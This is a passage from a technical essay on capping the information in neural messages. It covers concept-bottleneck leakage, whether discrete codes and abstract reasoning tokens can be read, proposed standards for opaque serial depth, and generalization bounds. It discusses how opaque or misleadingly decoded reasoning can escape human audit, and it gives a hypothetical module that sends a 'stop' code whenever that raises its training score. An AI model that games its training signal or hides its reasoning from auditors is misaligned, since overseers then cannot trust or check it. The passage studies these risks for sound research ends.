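The λ = 0.01 model almost never predicted all its concepts correctly, yet it classified species as accurately as the best hard model. The λ = 0.1 model may be more worrying in practice. Its species accuracy was ten points higher than with independent training, but its concept accuracy was nearly the same, so someone who checked only the concepts would have noticed nothing. When users supplied the true concepts, the jointly trained soft models got worse, while the hard ones improved.

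Rounding does not explain all of the hard models' advantage. Like the hard model's concept predictor, the one in the first row was trained on concepts alone, but it was 20 points less accurate. Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 passes over the data and the plain hard model for 150, which may account for much of that difference. The model in the last row improves on the plain hard model by using the fact that concepts depend on one another. Once it has predicted "fur", it can rule out "scales", while a model that predicts each concept separately can predict both.

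Rounding doesn't guarantee that the remaining bits mean what their names suggest, as the "has wings" example shows. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues add a safeguard by training the label predictor only on true concepts. This predictor is never trained on the concept predictor's mistakes, so it can't learn to treat "no wings" on a bat as a clue. Hard models trained jointly lack this safeguard.

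Even accurate bits can convey more than their designers intended if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images with random planes and recording which side of each plane an image fell on. As they added more of these hard concepts, a label predictor got better at telling odd digits from even ones, though soft scores for the same concepts always did better. One cut reveals little about where an image lies, but many together narrow it down. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that hard models can leak information through concepts irrelevant to the task. Each concept added to the list, even one that looks harmless, raises the cap by one bit.

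### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues' definition of leakage suggests a way to estimate it with two classifiers. One learns to predict the label from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts and the message together. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's.

In tests on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimate fell as it should in nearly all settings, though it was noisy and depended on the kind of classifier. In some of the smallest settings it was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity but can happen when one estimate is subtracted from another. The estimate also includes only leakage that the classifiers detect, so a low value doesn't show that the message has none.

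In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use a score that doesn't require estimating entropy. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the true values and once with the predicted values. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

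Suppose there are three concepts. The classifier with true values scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as the concepts are added, and the one with predicted values scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9.

- The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.167.
- The true values average 0.667, which leaves room for an improvement of 0.333.
- The leakage score is 0.167/0.333 = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Debole and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that classifies celebrities as male or female, in which the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. They found no strong correlation between the accuracy of concepts and their quality on measures such as this one.

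A simpler check is to round a soft model's concept scores and feed them back to its own label predictor. Rounding changes no concept, so any loss of accuracy suggests that the label predictor was using information in the digits that rounding removed. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used this check in a benchmark of four kinds of concept model. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that defines the types, so they knew which concepts mattered.

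Corrections usually made the models worse when an AI system had chosen or labelled the concepts. With labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, a standard concept model's accuracy dropped from 71.9 percent to 53.6 percent after users had corrected every uncertain concept perfectly. Feeding the models their own rounded answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage. Part of the drop may also occur because a label predictor trained only on intermediate scores handles exact zeros and ones poorly.

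One design, which represents each concept by a whole vector, lost almost nothing. But under the test's rules it needed corrections on only about 5 percent of the pictures, so the small loss is weak evidence that it leaked less.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The objective rewards each part of the representation, Z_j, for predicting its concept, C_j, which amounts to maximizing I(Z_j;C_j), but it doesn't penalize Z_j for encoding anything else. In the worst case, Z_j could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

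Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty. Once C_j is known, Z_j should reveal nothing more about the input X, so

I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0

Equivalently, X → C_j → Z_j is a Markov chain. In practice, the designers pick a target value for each concept, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and add noise of variance 1 to Z_j. The penalty is then proportional to

average of (z_j − t_j)²

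where z_j is the encoder's output before the noise and t_j is the target. Two birds with wings should both get a 3, so there are no free digits in which to record their species.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list and measured how much the representation still revealed about them. The table gives the share of a missing property's entropy that the representation removes beyond what the concepts explain. The minimal models are those with the strongest penalty.

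| Data | Missing information, ordinary model, % | Missing information, minimal model, % | Task accuracy, ordinary model, % | Task accuracy, minimal model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, coloured rooms | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB, birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

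The first two rows support the argument well. The task was to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts hardly reveal. The ordinary models did it almost perfectly, so they must have been using information beyond those concepts. The penalty removed this extra information and most of their accuracy at naming shapes. The accuracy of the concepts barely changed in any of the tests.

On photographs, the penalty did much less. Part of the reason may be that small leaks from each concept add up. If the squared deviation averages 0.1, the formula for a noisy channel limits each concept to ½ × log2(1.1) = 0.07 extra bits. The CIFAR-10 model's 64 concepts could therefore leak 4.4 bits together, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of its ten classes.

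The title is an overstatement for hard models, which do have a bottleneck of one bit per concept between the rounding and the label predictor. Almudévar and colleagues found that the representations in one kind of hard model held about as much missing information as those in ordinary models, but they measured this before the rounding, on values the label predictor never reads. The predictor's accuracy on MPI3D was 24.2 percent, about the same as with the strongest penalty.

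Rounding limits how much information a message can carry, whatever the input or encoder, but it doesn't determine what each bit means. The penalty pushes each value towards its intended meaning, but only on average and for data like the training set. A designer could use both by training with the penalty and rounding the values before sending them.

### The case for some leakage

Removing leakage can make a model useless if the concept list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the available information about the label that the concepts capture:

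I(L;C) / I(L;C,X)

In the example with sparrows, bats and dogs, the picture determines the label, which has 1 bit of entropy. The concept "has wings" provides 0.61 bits of information about the label, so its completeness is 61 percent. A model that sends only the true concept can reach at most 90 percent accuracy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with minimal leakage reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A model that also sent 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts about equally well.

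A shortage of bits can't explain the lower figure, because 22 bits are nearly three times what it takes to name one of 200 species. The 22 concepts are poorly suited to telling the species apart, and training that keeps each bit matched to its named concept prevents the model from using the bits for more helpful distinctions.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the message, R, must supply the information about the label L that the input X contains but the concepts C lack, so that I(L;R|C) ≈ I(L;X|C). The information about each concept must also be in the part of the message that a user changes when correcting that concept, so that the correction has its intended effect. To encourage this, training adds a second label error, calculated with every concept set to its true value, which rewards the model for putting extra information where corrections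 won't erase it.

This worked well in the experiments, where several leaky models that had ignored corrections began to benefit from them. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that mattered most for each species in the leaky model with the added error and in the minimal-leakage model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two runs of the minimal-leakage model and 2.01 for a leaky model without the added error. This is good evidence that the leaky model with the added error used the named concepts in much the same way as the minimal-leakage model, but it doesn't show what this leaky model did with its 500 other inputs.

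The defence is persuasive for people who want accurate predictions and useful corrections. It doesn't help someone who wants to limit what the label predictor can learn, because 500 numbers of 32 bits each can carry 16,000 bits that bypass the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading patterns or violate privacy, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to rebut the objection.

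Designers who need both accuracy and a cap can add unlabelled bits instead of unlabelled numbers. Havasi and colleagues added 100 of them for the birds. With incomplete concept lists, these bits brought hard models up to the accuracy of soft ones, and corrections still worked. They raise the cap by exactly 100 bits, and a designer can choose a smaller number. Just 8 extra bits would be enough to identify any of the 200 species, which could make the named concepts unnecessary.

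### What freezing an interface secures

Engineers often freeze part of a system so that training can't change it. This can keep some aspects of a message's meaning fixed.

| Frozen part | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | The list of codes, and so the cap | Which inputs get each code, and how the receiver acts on it |
| Receiver | The response to each code, given the same memory and other inputs | Which inputs get each code |
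| Sender | Which code each input gets | What the receiver does with the codes |
| All three | The whole path from input to response | Which inputs arrive |

A code's meaning can change if the sender keeps learning, even when the codebook and the receiver are both frozen. In the "has wings" example, both versions of the bit use the same two values and the label predictor responds to them in the same way, so only the sender differs. A frozen receiver may even make the change easier, since it gives the sender a fixed target. If the planning module always stops the robot on code 40, a retrained vision module can learn to send code 40 whenever stopping would improve its training score, whether or not anyone is in the way.

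When the sender is frozen, the receiver can still learn to rely on concepts that have nothing to do with its answer. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) discusses models that use a frozen image encoder and a fixed list of concepts written in ordinary language. The encoder turns a picture into a vector, and each concept's score measures how far that vector points in the concept's direction. Only the layer that turns these scores into an answer is trained. That layer may classify cats using concepts like "doors" and "body paint", which belong to vehicles.

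Earlier work that Wang and Paschke cite found that even random concepts keep accuracy high once there are nearly as many of them as numbers in the vector. This is because scores in d independent directions give d equations for a vector's d unknown numbers, which determine the vector completely, whatever the directions are named.

With everything frozen, the same input always produces the same response, as long as the modules use no random numbers and the side information is the same. But people may not know what that response will be for an input unlike any they have tested. Skirzyński and colleagues built such a case with robots that had ten kinds of feet, five flat and five pointy. The training set showed only six of these kinds, and one concept list had a separate entry for each of the six. A robot with any other kind of foot got a 0 for all six entries, so there was no way to indicate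 whether its feet were flat or pointy.

After users had corrected every concept, the standard model was correct for 92 percent of robots with familiar feet and 77 percent of those with new ones. With a single concept for flat or pointy feet, accuracy was 93 percent on familiar feet and 91 percent on new ones. The weights and the cap on information were the same for familiar and new robots. The code for "none of the six" never appeared in training, and on new data it covered both flat and pointy feet.

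After retraining a sender, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and count how many messages changed. In the "has wings" example, the message would change for every bat, or 10 percent of the pictures. Even if no messages change, the new sender may be following a different rule. With a one-bit message and 2^20 possible images, 2^1,038,576 different rules give the same answers on any 10,000 stored images. Trained networks usually treat similar images alike, so matching messages are better evidence than that count implies, but the check can't detect a new response to something that appears in none of the stored images.

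## Whether narrow messages can be read

When nobody has fixed what a code means, people can still try to infer it from how the modules use it. This looks much easier with codes than with vectors, because the robot has only 512 codes and someone could write a dictionary with an entry for each.

### Compiling a dictionary

To write an entry for a code, an auditor can run the vision module on many stored images and collect the ones that produce it. If 95 of the 100 images with code 40 in first position show someone in the robot's path, the code may mean "person ahead". The auditor can then test this by changing only that code, keeping the other seven codes and the planning module's other inputs the same. Replacing code 40 should stop the robot from braking, and putting it in first position in a message about an empty corridor should make the robot brake.

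An auditor can collect the images that produce a given code to learn when the sender uses it, and substitute one code for another to learn what the receiver does with it. Both are harder with continuous vectors, because two images almost never produce exactly the same vector, so the auditor first has to decide which vectors count as the same message.

The work of reading a message also depends on how its codes divide up the information. Suppose a 9-bit message reports a person's direction, distance and speed, with eight possible values for each. If each property has its own code, the dictionary needs 3 × 8 = 24 entries. A single code from a list of 512 carries the same 9 bits, but its dictionary needs 512 entries, one for every combination.

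### Codes that depend on one another

A dictionary that defines each code separately can miss what codes mean together. For example, the vision module might send a random first code, then repeat it if someone is in the path or send a different random code if not. The planning module would brake when the two codes match.

Every code then goes with the same mix of images, so collecting the images for a code doesn't reveal what it means. Substituting a different code for either one in a matching pair does stop the braking. But an auditor who tried this on one message might conclude that code 40 means "brake", which would be wrong for the next message.

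Finding such rules requires replacing two or more codes at once. Each message has 8 × 511 = 4,088 possible replacements of one code, which a computer can test quickly, but about 7.3 million replacements of two codes. The planning module may also respond differently to the same codes when the operator's instruction changes, so each result holds only for the side information used in the test.

Training probably wouldn't scramble codes this thoroughly, but it's normal for a code's meaning to depend somewhat on context. English speakers can tell which kind of "bank" a sentence is about because they have years of practice with the language, but nobody has that practice with a new codebook.

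### Codes for concepts in language models

Researchers have used codebooks to look for concepts inside existing language models. Earlier methods grouped a model's internal vectors into clusters, or used sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), Garg, Yu and colleagues object that autoencoders often split one concept across many features. Their method gives each word exactly one of 400 codes, based on its vector at one layer, and trains a decoder to predict the word's vector at a higher layer.

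A choice among 400 codes carries at most 8.6 bits, but the decoder can receive more than that because it also takes the unquantized vectors as input. The language model itself never uses the codes, so they at best summarize what the model does.

The tests covered four language models and three tasks: judging film reviews as positive or negative, spotting toxic comments and sorting news into four topics. One measure was label purity, the share of a code's words that come from texts with that code's most common label. On the two-class tasks it averaged 60 to 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for random assignment. On the news task it was 35 to 47 percent, compared with 25 percent for random assignment. Some codes occurred with only one label, but a typical code just occurred more often with one label than with any other.

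Context affected which code a word got. For 28 to 76 percent of content words, the most common code changed with the label of the text. "Entertainment" got code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. This helps someone reading the codes, because they distinguish uses that the word alone doesn't. But a dictionary of codes works only if each code keeps its meaning across contexts, and these results don't show whether it does.

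To test whether codes affect predictions, Garg and colleagues found the most influential word in each text and removed the direction of that word's code from the vector for the whole text. With the model RoBERTa and film reviews, a small classifier's accuracy fell from 87.8 to 5.9 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the removal seems to have reversed most answers. Removing the direction of another code in use left accuracy at 62.0 percent. The effect was much smaller with LLaMA-2-7B and news articles, where accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 87.6 percent.

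In a human study, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews. Each cloud showed the words that shared a code with the most influential word in the review. Without seeing the review, the participants guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for word clouds from the older clustering method.

That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The participants mostly agreed with one another, so the difference amounts to about five reviews out of 19. They also had to give only a one-bit answer about a code that can carry 8.6 bits. Four language models rated how well the codes explained predictions, on a scale where 1 is poor, 2 is fair and 3 is good, and the average was 1.89.

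A smaller codebook may be harder to read. Garg and colleagues argue that with 50 codes, several concepts have to share each one. If so, lowering the information limit leaves fewer codes to interpret but makes each code's meaning less specific.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought

Some language models now write codes as part of their reasoning. In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which Ramji and colleagues published in April 2026, a model gets 64 new tokens that have no prior meaning. They have names like "TOKEN_F", and their embeddings start out random. Before answering a question, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens. The software enforces this limit and blocks all other tokens during this stage.

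Each abstract token carries at most log2 64 = 6 bits, so the longest sequence carries at most 128 × 6 = 768 bits, about as much as 45 ordinary tokens.

Because the new tokens mean nothing at first, the model has to learn to use them:

1. The model gets a question, a written chain of reasoning, a sequence of abstract tokens and the correct answer. It learns to predict the answer while attending to the question and the abstract tokens, but not to the written reasoning. In the first round, the software picks the abstract tokens at random. In later rounds, the model picks them after reading the question and the reasoning.
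2. The written reasoning is gone. The model picks abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on that sequence and the correct answer.
3. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning begins. The model makes several attempts at each question, another language model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The table compares this method with ordinary written reasoning on Qwen3-8B, both trained with reinforcement learning. The benchmarks cover mathematics, general instructions, questions that combine several facts, graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

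| Benchmark | Score, written reasoning | Score, abstract tokens | Total tokens, written reasoning | Total tokens, abstract tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 1,671 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 | 60.8 | 496 | 225 |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 58.8 | 735 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 50.5 | 1,382 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 9,343 | 3,438 |

The scores are close, and Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, which matches 1,671/144 in the first row. But these totals also include the text of the answer. On AIME, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract ones, and the other 96 percent or so are nearly all ordinary text. The model probably did much of its reasoning on those problems in the answer itself.

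#### What the stated bound covers

The paper also gives an information bound, which is easy to mistake for the 768-bit cap. Write W for the written reasoning used in training, A for the answer, Q for the question, Z for the abstract tokens and H for the hidden states at those tokens' positions. The bound is

I(W;A|Q,Z) ≤ I(W;H|Q,Z)

Both sides of the formula are conditioned on the tokens Z, so it bounds the information the answer gets from the written reasoning beyond what the tokens provide. This extra information travels through the hidden states.

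In the first round of training, the software picks the tokens at random, so their identities carry no information about the written reasoning. Their number carries a little, because longer steps tend to get more tokens. But information about the reasoning can still reach the answer through the hidden states at those positions, which attend to the reasoning and which the answer attends to. In the earlier example of a model that stores about a million bits per position, 128 positions would hold 134 million bits.

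After training, the model has no written reasoning to draw on, and the question and the tokens determine its hidden states. A person or a separate model that receives only the tokens then gets at most 768 bits. The answering model also has the question and everything it has computed from it, so it could in principle use the tokens as little more than positions at which to compute.

#### Whether the tokens form a language

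Several tests suggest that the tokens carry useful information. On MATH-500, shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, about the same as before this training. Stopping after 32 tokens, or 192 bits, lowered it to 84.6 percent. A model given the same "pause" token repeatedly scored 78.6 percent.

If order matters, a dictionary with 64 entries won't explain the sequences, because there are 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs. The shuffling test doesn't settle whether order matters, since a shuffled sequence is also unlike anything in the model's training and could disrupt its performance for that reason alone. A model trained to drop its written steps one by one reached 88.6 percent accuracy, so most of these problems don't seem to need abstract tokens.

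After reinforcement learning, the model used a few tokens very often and most tokens rarely. The frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned meaningful concepts and reused them, but that conclusion seems too strong, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow a power law.

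The pattern reduces the number of bits in use. If the second most common token occurred half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, each token would have an entropy of 4.9 bits instead of 6. A full sequence would then carry at most about 620 bits. Knowing this doesn't make the sequence readable, and the paper leaves the study of what the tokens mean to future work.

### Codes trained to be decoded

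Designers can also train codes that another network can turn back into text. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, first render written reasoning as an image. An encoder compresses the image into vectors and replaces each with the nearest of 10,000 codes, while a decoder learns to reconstruct the original text from the codes. A language model then learns to write the codes before answering.

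Reinforcement learning adds a reward for decodable reasoning. The decoder translates the model's codes into text, and a second language model answers the question given that text. The first model receives part of its reward if the second model's answer is right. In one version of the system, removing this reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 63.3 to 59.6 percent. The reward is only a loose check on the translation, because the second model is also given the question and may solve it without using the text.

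On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 27.4 percent with no reasoning, 62.2 percent with an average of 6.5 codes, and 83.1 percent with about 120 tokens of written reasoning. Each code carries 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry about 86 bits.

The evidence that people can follow the decoded reasoning comes from six examples, some of which are easy to follow. In one, the calculation is correct (9 pizzas times 10 slices, divided by 2), but the stated answer is that 45 people were at a party, when the question was how many slices each person gets. In another, the name Eliza changes to Ethan.

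In a third, worse example, the question describes a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, sold at $1.50 each, and asks how long it takes to make money. The decoded text multiplies the $90 by the $1.50, but the model gives the correct answer, one year.

A likely reason is that the decoder receives only the codes, while the language model also receives the question. The codes don't need to repeat Eliza's name or the number of lemons, so the decoder has to invent them. These errors don't stop the model from getting the right answer, and Chang and colleagues call them inconsequential, but an auditor who relied on the decoded text about the lemon tree would have a false account of the calculation.

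A better test would be to replace the code that decodes to "9 pizzas" with one that decodes to "8 pizzas". If the model's answer changed from 45 to 40, this would be good evidence that the decoded text matches how the model uses the codes.

A system can also document the language its agents invent. The agents that Pei and colleagues study invent compact notations for reasoning, and the system stores each notation with a text card listing its symbols, grammar and rules. A person can read the card, but someone would still have to check that the models follow it.

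### Which steps should count as readable

These differences matter for measuring opaque serial depth, the longest computation between two points that people can read. Someone has to decide which points qualify. Sheffield and colleagues propose to decide by where the tokens came from, without testing whether anyone can read them. Their argument is that a model trained to predict human writing learns to use words roughly as people do. A point in the computation qualifies if it meets these conditions:

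- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, which includes computer code and images as well as prose.
- Virtually all the possible outputs got their meaning from that training. The exceptions are markers with a defined purpose, such as the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its hidden states as blocks of text.
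- Training doesn't pass gradients back through the outputs.

Abstract tokens fail the second condition, so a model that writes 128 of them can have up to 128 times the opaque depth of a single pass. The 10,000 decodable codes would apparently fail it too, even though a decoder translates them.

Ordinary text meets the standard even if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to apply the standard before training a model, and legibility can only be checked afterwards. Requiring legible reasoning might also push developers to train for clean-looking text, which could make the reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

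They also consider a test that rephrases each reasoning step and checks whether the model still performs as well. If the reasoning contained an unexplained 20-digit number, which can carry 66 bits that mean nothing to a human reader, the rephrasing system could replace it with a random one. This test comes closer to measuring what people can understand, but it too can only be run once the model exists.

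#### A bit limit as the standard

The simplest alternative is to count any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time. Sheffield and colleagues find this appealing because a bit limit can be specified almost completely in formal terms, without judging how a model was trained. The limit would still exclude models that pass whole vectors from one step to the next. They think such designs may offer a real advantage over written reasoning sooner than abstract tokens do, so the limit might rule out the kind of opaque reasoning developers are most likely to adopt.

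Its main fault is that it treats abstract tokens as if they were English. No threshold can fix this. An abstract token carries at most 6 bits and an ordinary one about 17, so any threshold low enough to exclude abstract tokens would also exclude ordinary text.

The second problem is the caching loophole described earlier, for which Sheffield and colleagues suggest two possible repairs. A rule could limit total output bits to a fixed fraction of the arithmetic operations performed. Or it could require that no token take more than a fixed multiple of the average computation per token, excluding the initial reading of the prompt. Both would need exceptions. For example, a system that controls a robot in real time might legitimately need much more computation at some moments than at others.

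A bit limit could also supplement the language-based standard. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that people would find a model's reasoning harder to follow if it writes many tokens in parallel. They would be comfortable with a model writing a sentence at a time, but not 10,000 tokens. However, they note that a tighter limit might encourage a model to pack more into each token, which would make the text less readable. They don't know which effect would be stronger.

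## What a cap implies for errors and outcomes

Even when nobody can read a module's messages, a cap on their information limits how much they can improve the receiver's chances of succeeding at a task. This limit is most useful for tasks the receiver would almost certainly fail without help. The cap doesn't limit how much damage a single message can do.

### Success at any task

Suppose the planning module has to do something that depends on X, and its best chance of success without a message is p. Assume also that its other inputs are independent of X. The limit on guessing then carries over, and a b-bit message can raise the chance to at most 2^b × p:

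1. For each of the N = 2^b possible messages, the receiver has a strategy that it follows when that message arrives.
2. A receiver that always followed one of these strategies, whatever the message, would be acting without information about X. Each strategy therefore succeeds with probability at most p.
3. The receiver can succeed only if at least one of the N strategies works for the actual X. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule called the union bound. So

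P(success) ≤ p + p + … + p = N × p = 2^b × p

For example, a burglar who gets one try at a lock with a million combinations has a 1 in a million chance of opening it. A 3-bit hint has eight possible values, so it can raise that chance to at most 8 in a million. It can do this by identifying which eighth of the combinations contains the right one, which leaves 125,000 candidates. A 17-bit hint can raise the chance to at most about 13 percent, and 20 bits are enough to identify the combination.

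If the burglar already knows three of the six digits, p is 1 in 1,000, and the 3-bit hint can raise the chance of success to at most 8 in 1,000. Like the bound on guessing, this bound rules out little when p is already high.

As with the gain functions described earlier, the designers don't have to know which task the receiver will attempt. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) study guesses about any partly random function of X in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, and the factor of N limits these guesses too. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the limit to receivers that give probabilities instead of a single guess.

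The bound fails for rewards that can be negative. Suppose a correct bet on a fair coin wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. The expected gain is zero without a message and $1 with a 1-bit message, and $1 is not a multiple of zero.

### Rare accidents

The union bound also limits the probability of accidents. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses it to limit the probability of a misleading result in data analysis, but the proof works for any bad event.

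Suppose that, for any fixed message, the planning module would hit someone in at most one image in a billion. If the vision module then chooses among 1,024 messages (10 bits), the chance of a collision is at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. With 72 bits, the same calculation gives a bound far above 1, which guarantees nothing. For the bound to be useful, each fixed message would need a collision probability well below 2 × 10^−22.

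An average limit on information is much weaker, as it was for guessing. Dwork and colleagues point out that k bits of mutual information can raise the probability of an event from δ to as much as

k / (2 × log2(1/δ))

For 10 bits and a one-in-a-billion event, this is 10 / (2 × 29.9), or about 17 percent.

### The link to generalization

A trained model may do worse on new data than on its training data because it has fitted accidental features of the training examples. To fit those features, it must contain information about the examples, so a limit on that information also limits how much the training score can overstate performance on new data.

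Suppose training picks one of 1,024 classifiers, using 10,000 examples. For a classifier fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on the examples is more than 3 percentage points from its true error rate:

2 × e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.03²) = 3.0 × 10^−8

The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,024 is at most 1,024 times as high, or 0.003 percent. The training score is therefore reliable even though training picked the classifier for its performance on those same examples.

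Analysts often reuse held-out test data until their models fit it by accident. To reduce this risk, Dwork and colleagues cap how much information analysts get about the data. One of their methods gives only a yes-or-no answer about each new model. If at most five of 1,000 answers are warnings, there are about 8.3 × 10^12 possible sequences of answers, so the analysts get at most 43 bits about the test data instead of 1,000.

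Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use mutual information instead of a count. Let D be the training data, W the trained model and n the number of examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap between training loss and true loss is at most

√( I(D;W) / 2n )

The information here is in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. If W can take only k values, I(D;W) is at most ln k.

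A limit on average information is again a weaker guarantee than a limit on the number of possible models. Suppose someone wants 99 percent confidence that the gap is below 0.05. If training picks one of 30^15 models, its choice carries at most 51.0 nats, and the counting argument requires about 11,300 examples. If we know only that the mutual information is at most 51.0 nats, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 4.1 million.

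### The theorems for discrete communication

In Discrete-Valued Neural Communication, a message consists of G codes from a codebook of L entries. Liu and colleagues prove one theorem for these messages and another for continuous ones.

The discrete theorem assumes a fixed codebook and n independent samples. Take any loss that depends on the message, but count it only when the message is one particular combination of codes. Let α be the largest size of that loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average differs from the true average, for every combination at once, by at most

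α × √( (G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The continuous theorem concerns vectors of m numbers with length at most R. It covers the possible vectors with small balls of radius R/(2√n) and counts the loss only inside one ball. It also requires that the loss change by at most c times the distance between two vectors in the ball. If a share f of the samples falls in the ball, the gap is at most

α × √( (m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + c × f × R/√n

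The paper's illustration uses 15 codes from a codebook of 30 and vectors with about 100,000 dimensions. With 10,000 samples, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

- For the codes, G ln L = 15 × 3.40 = 51.0 and ln(2/δ) = 3.7. The bound is √(54.7/20,000) = 0.05.
- For the vectors, m ln(4√(nm)) = 100,000 × 11.75 = 1,175,000. The bound is √(1,175,000/20,000) = 7.7, even without the last term.

If a loss lies between 0 and 1, its generalization gap can't exceed 1, so a bound of 7.7 tells us nothing about the gap's size. The true gap for continuous networks could still be small, so the bound isn't evidence that they generalize badly.

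The figure of 0.05 is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each combination's share of the loss, not to the whole loss. There are 1.4 × 10^22 combinations, so adding up their limits gives a total too large to be useful. A theorem in the appendix covers the whole loss and allows for a codebook learned from the data, but it contains L^G where the simpler theorem has G ln L, so with the same numbers its bound is about 2 billion.

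| What is limited | What the bound covers | Bound for 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Each message, to 30^15 values, with a fixed codebook | The loss from one combination of codes | 0.05 |
| Each message, to 30^15 values, with a learned codebook | The whole loss | about 2 billion |
| Each message, to 100,000 dimensions | The loss from one small region | at least 7.7 |
| The trained model, to 51.0 nats about its training data | The average gap for the whole loss | 0.05 |

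The last row shows what a strong guarantee would require, and a cap on messages doesn't provide it. A network that sends 73.6-bit messages can still have a million 16-bit weights, which can store up to 16 million bits about the training data. For 16 million bits, Xu and Raginsky's formula gives a bound of about 23.5.

### Experiments with discrete messages

The evidence that discrete messages improve generalization comes mainly from experiments. In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared networks with and without quantized communication, mostly on test data unlike the training data. Among graph networks trained on scenes with five objects, the quantized versions were better at predicting movements in scenes with two or three. They also did better when the balls in a physics simulation changed size.

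On test sequences that began at different frames, the average score rose in all eight Atari games. It rose from 0.144 to 0.297 in Pong but only from 0.923 to 0.950 in Boxing. The paper describes six of the gains as statistically significant, although only five of its p-values are below 0.05.

More bits didn't always improve accuracy. On the visual reasoning benchmark, the transformer answered 57.3 percent of questions about three objects correctly without quantization, 58.5 percent with one code per vector, 62.7 percent with eight and 61.3 percent with sixteen.

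The best cap may differ from one input to the next, since a crowded scene takes more bits to describe than an empty one. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives a network several codebooks with different sizes and message lengths. The network picks one for each input, and training penalizes choices that allow more bits.

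They tested this on seven Atari games and a grid world of moving shapes. The table gives prediction scores, where higher is better, for familiar images and for images cropped in ten ways not used in training. The adaptive scores are for the version that did best on average.

| Task | Familiar: continuous | Familiar: fixed codes | Familiar: adaptive codes | Cropped: continuous | Cropped: fixed codes | Cropped: adaptive codes |
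|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.251 | 0.271 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| MsPacman | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.051 |
| Shapes | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.601 |

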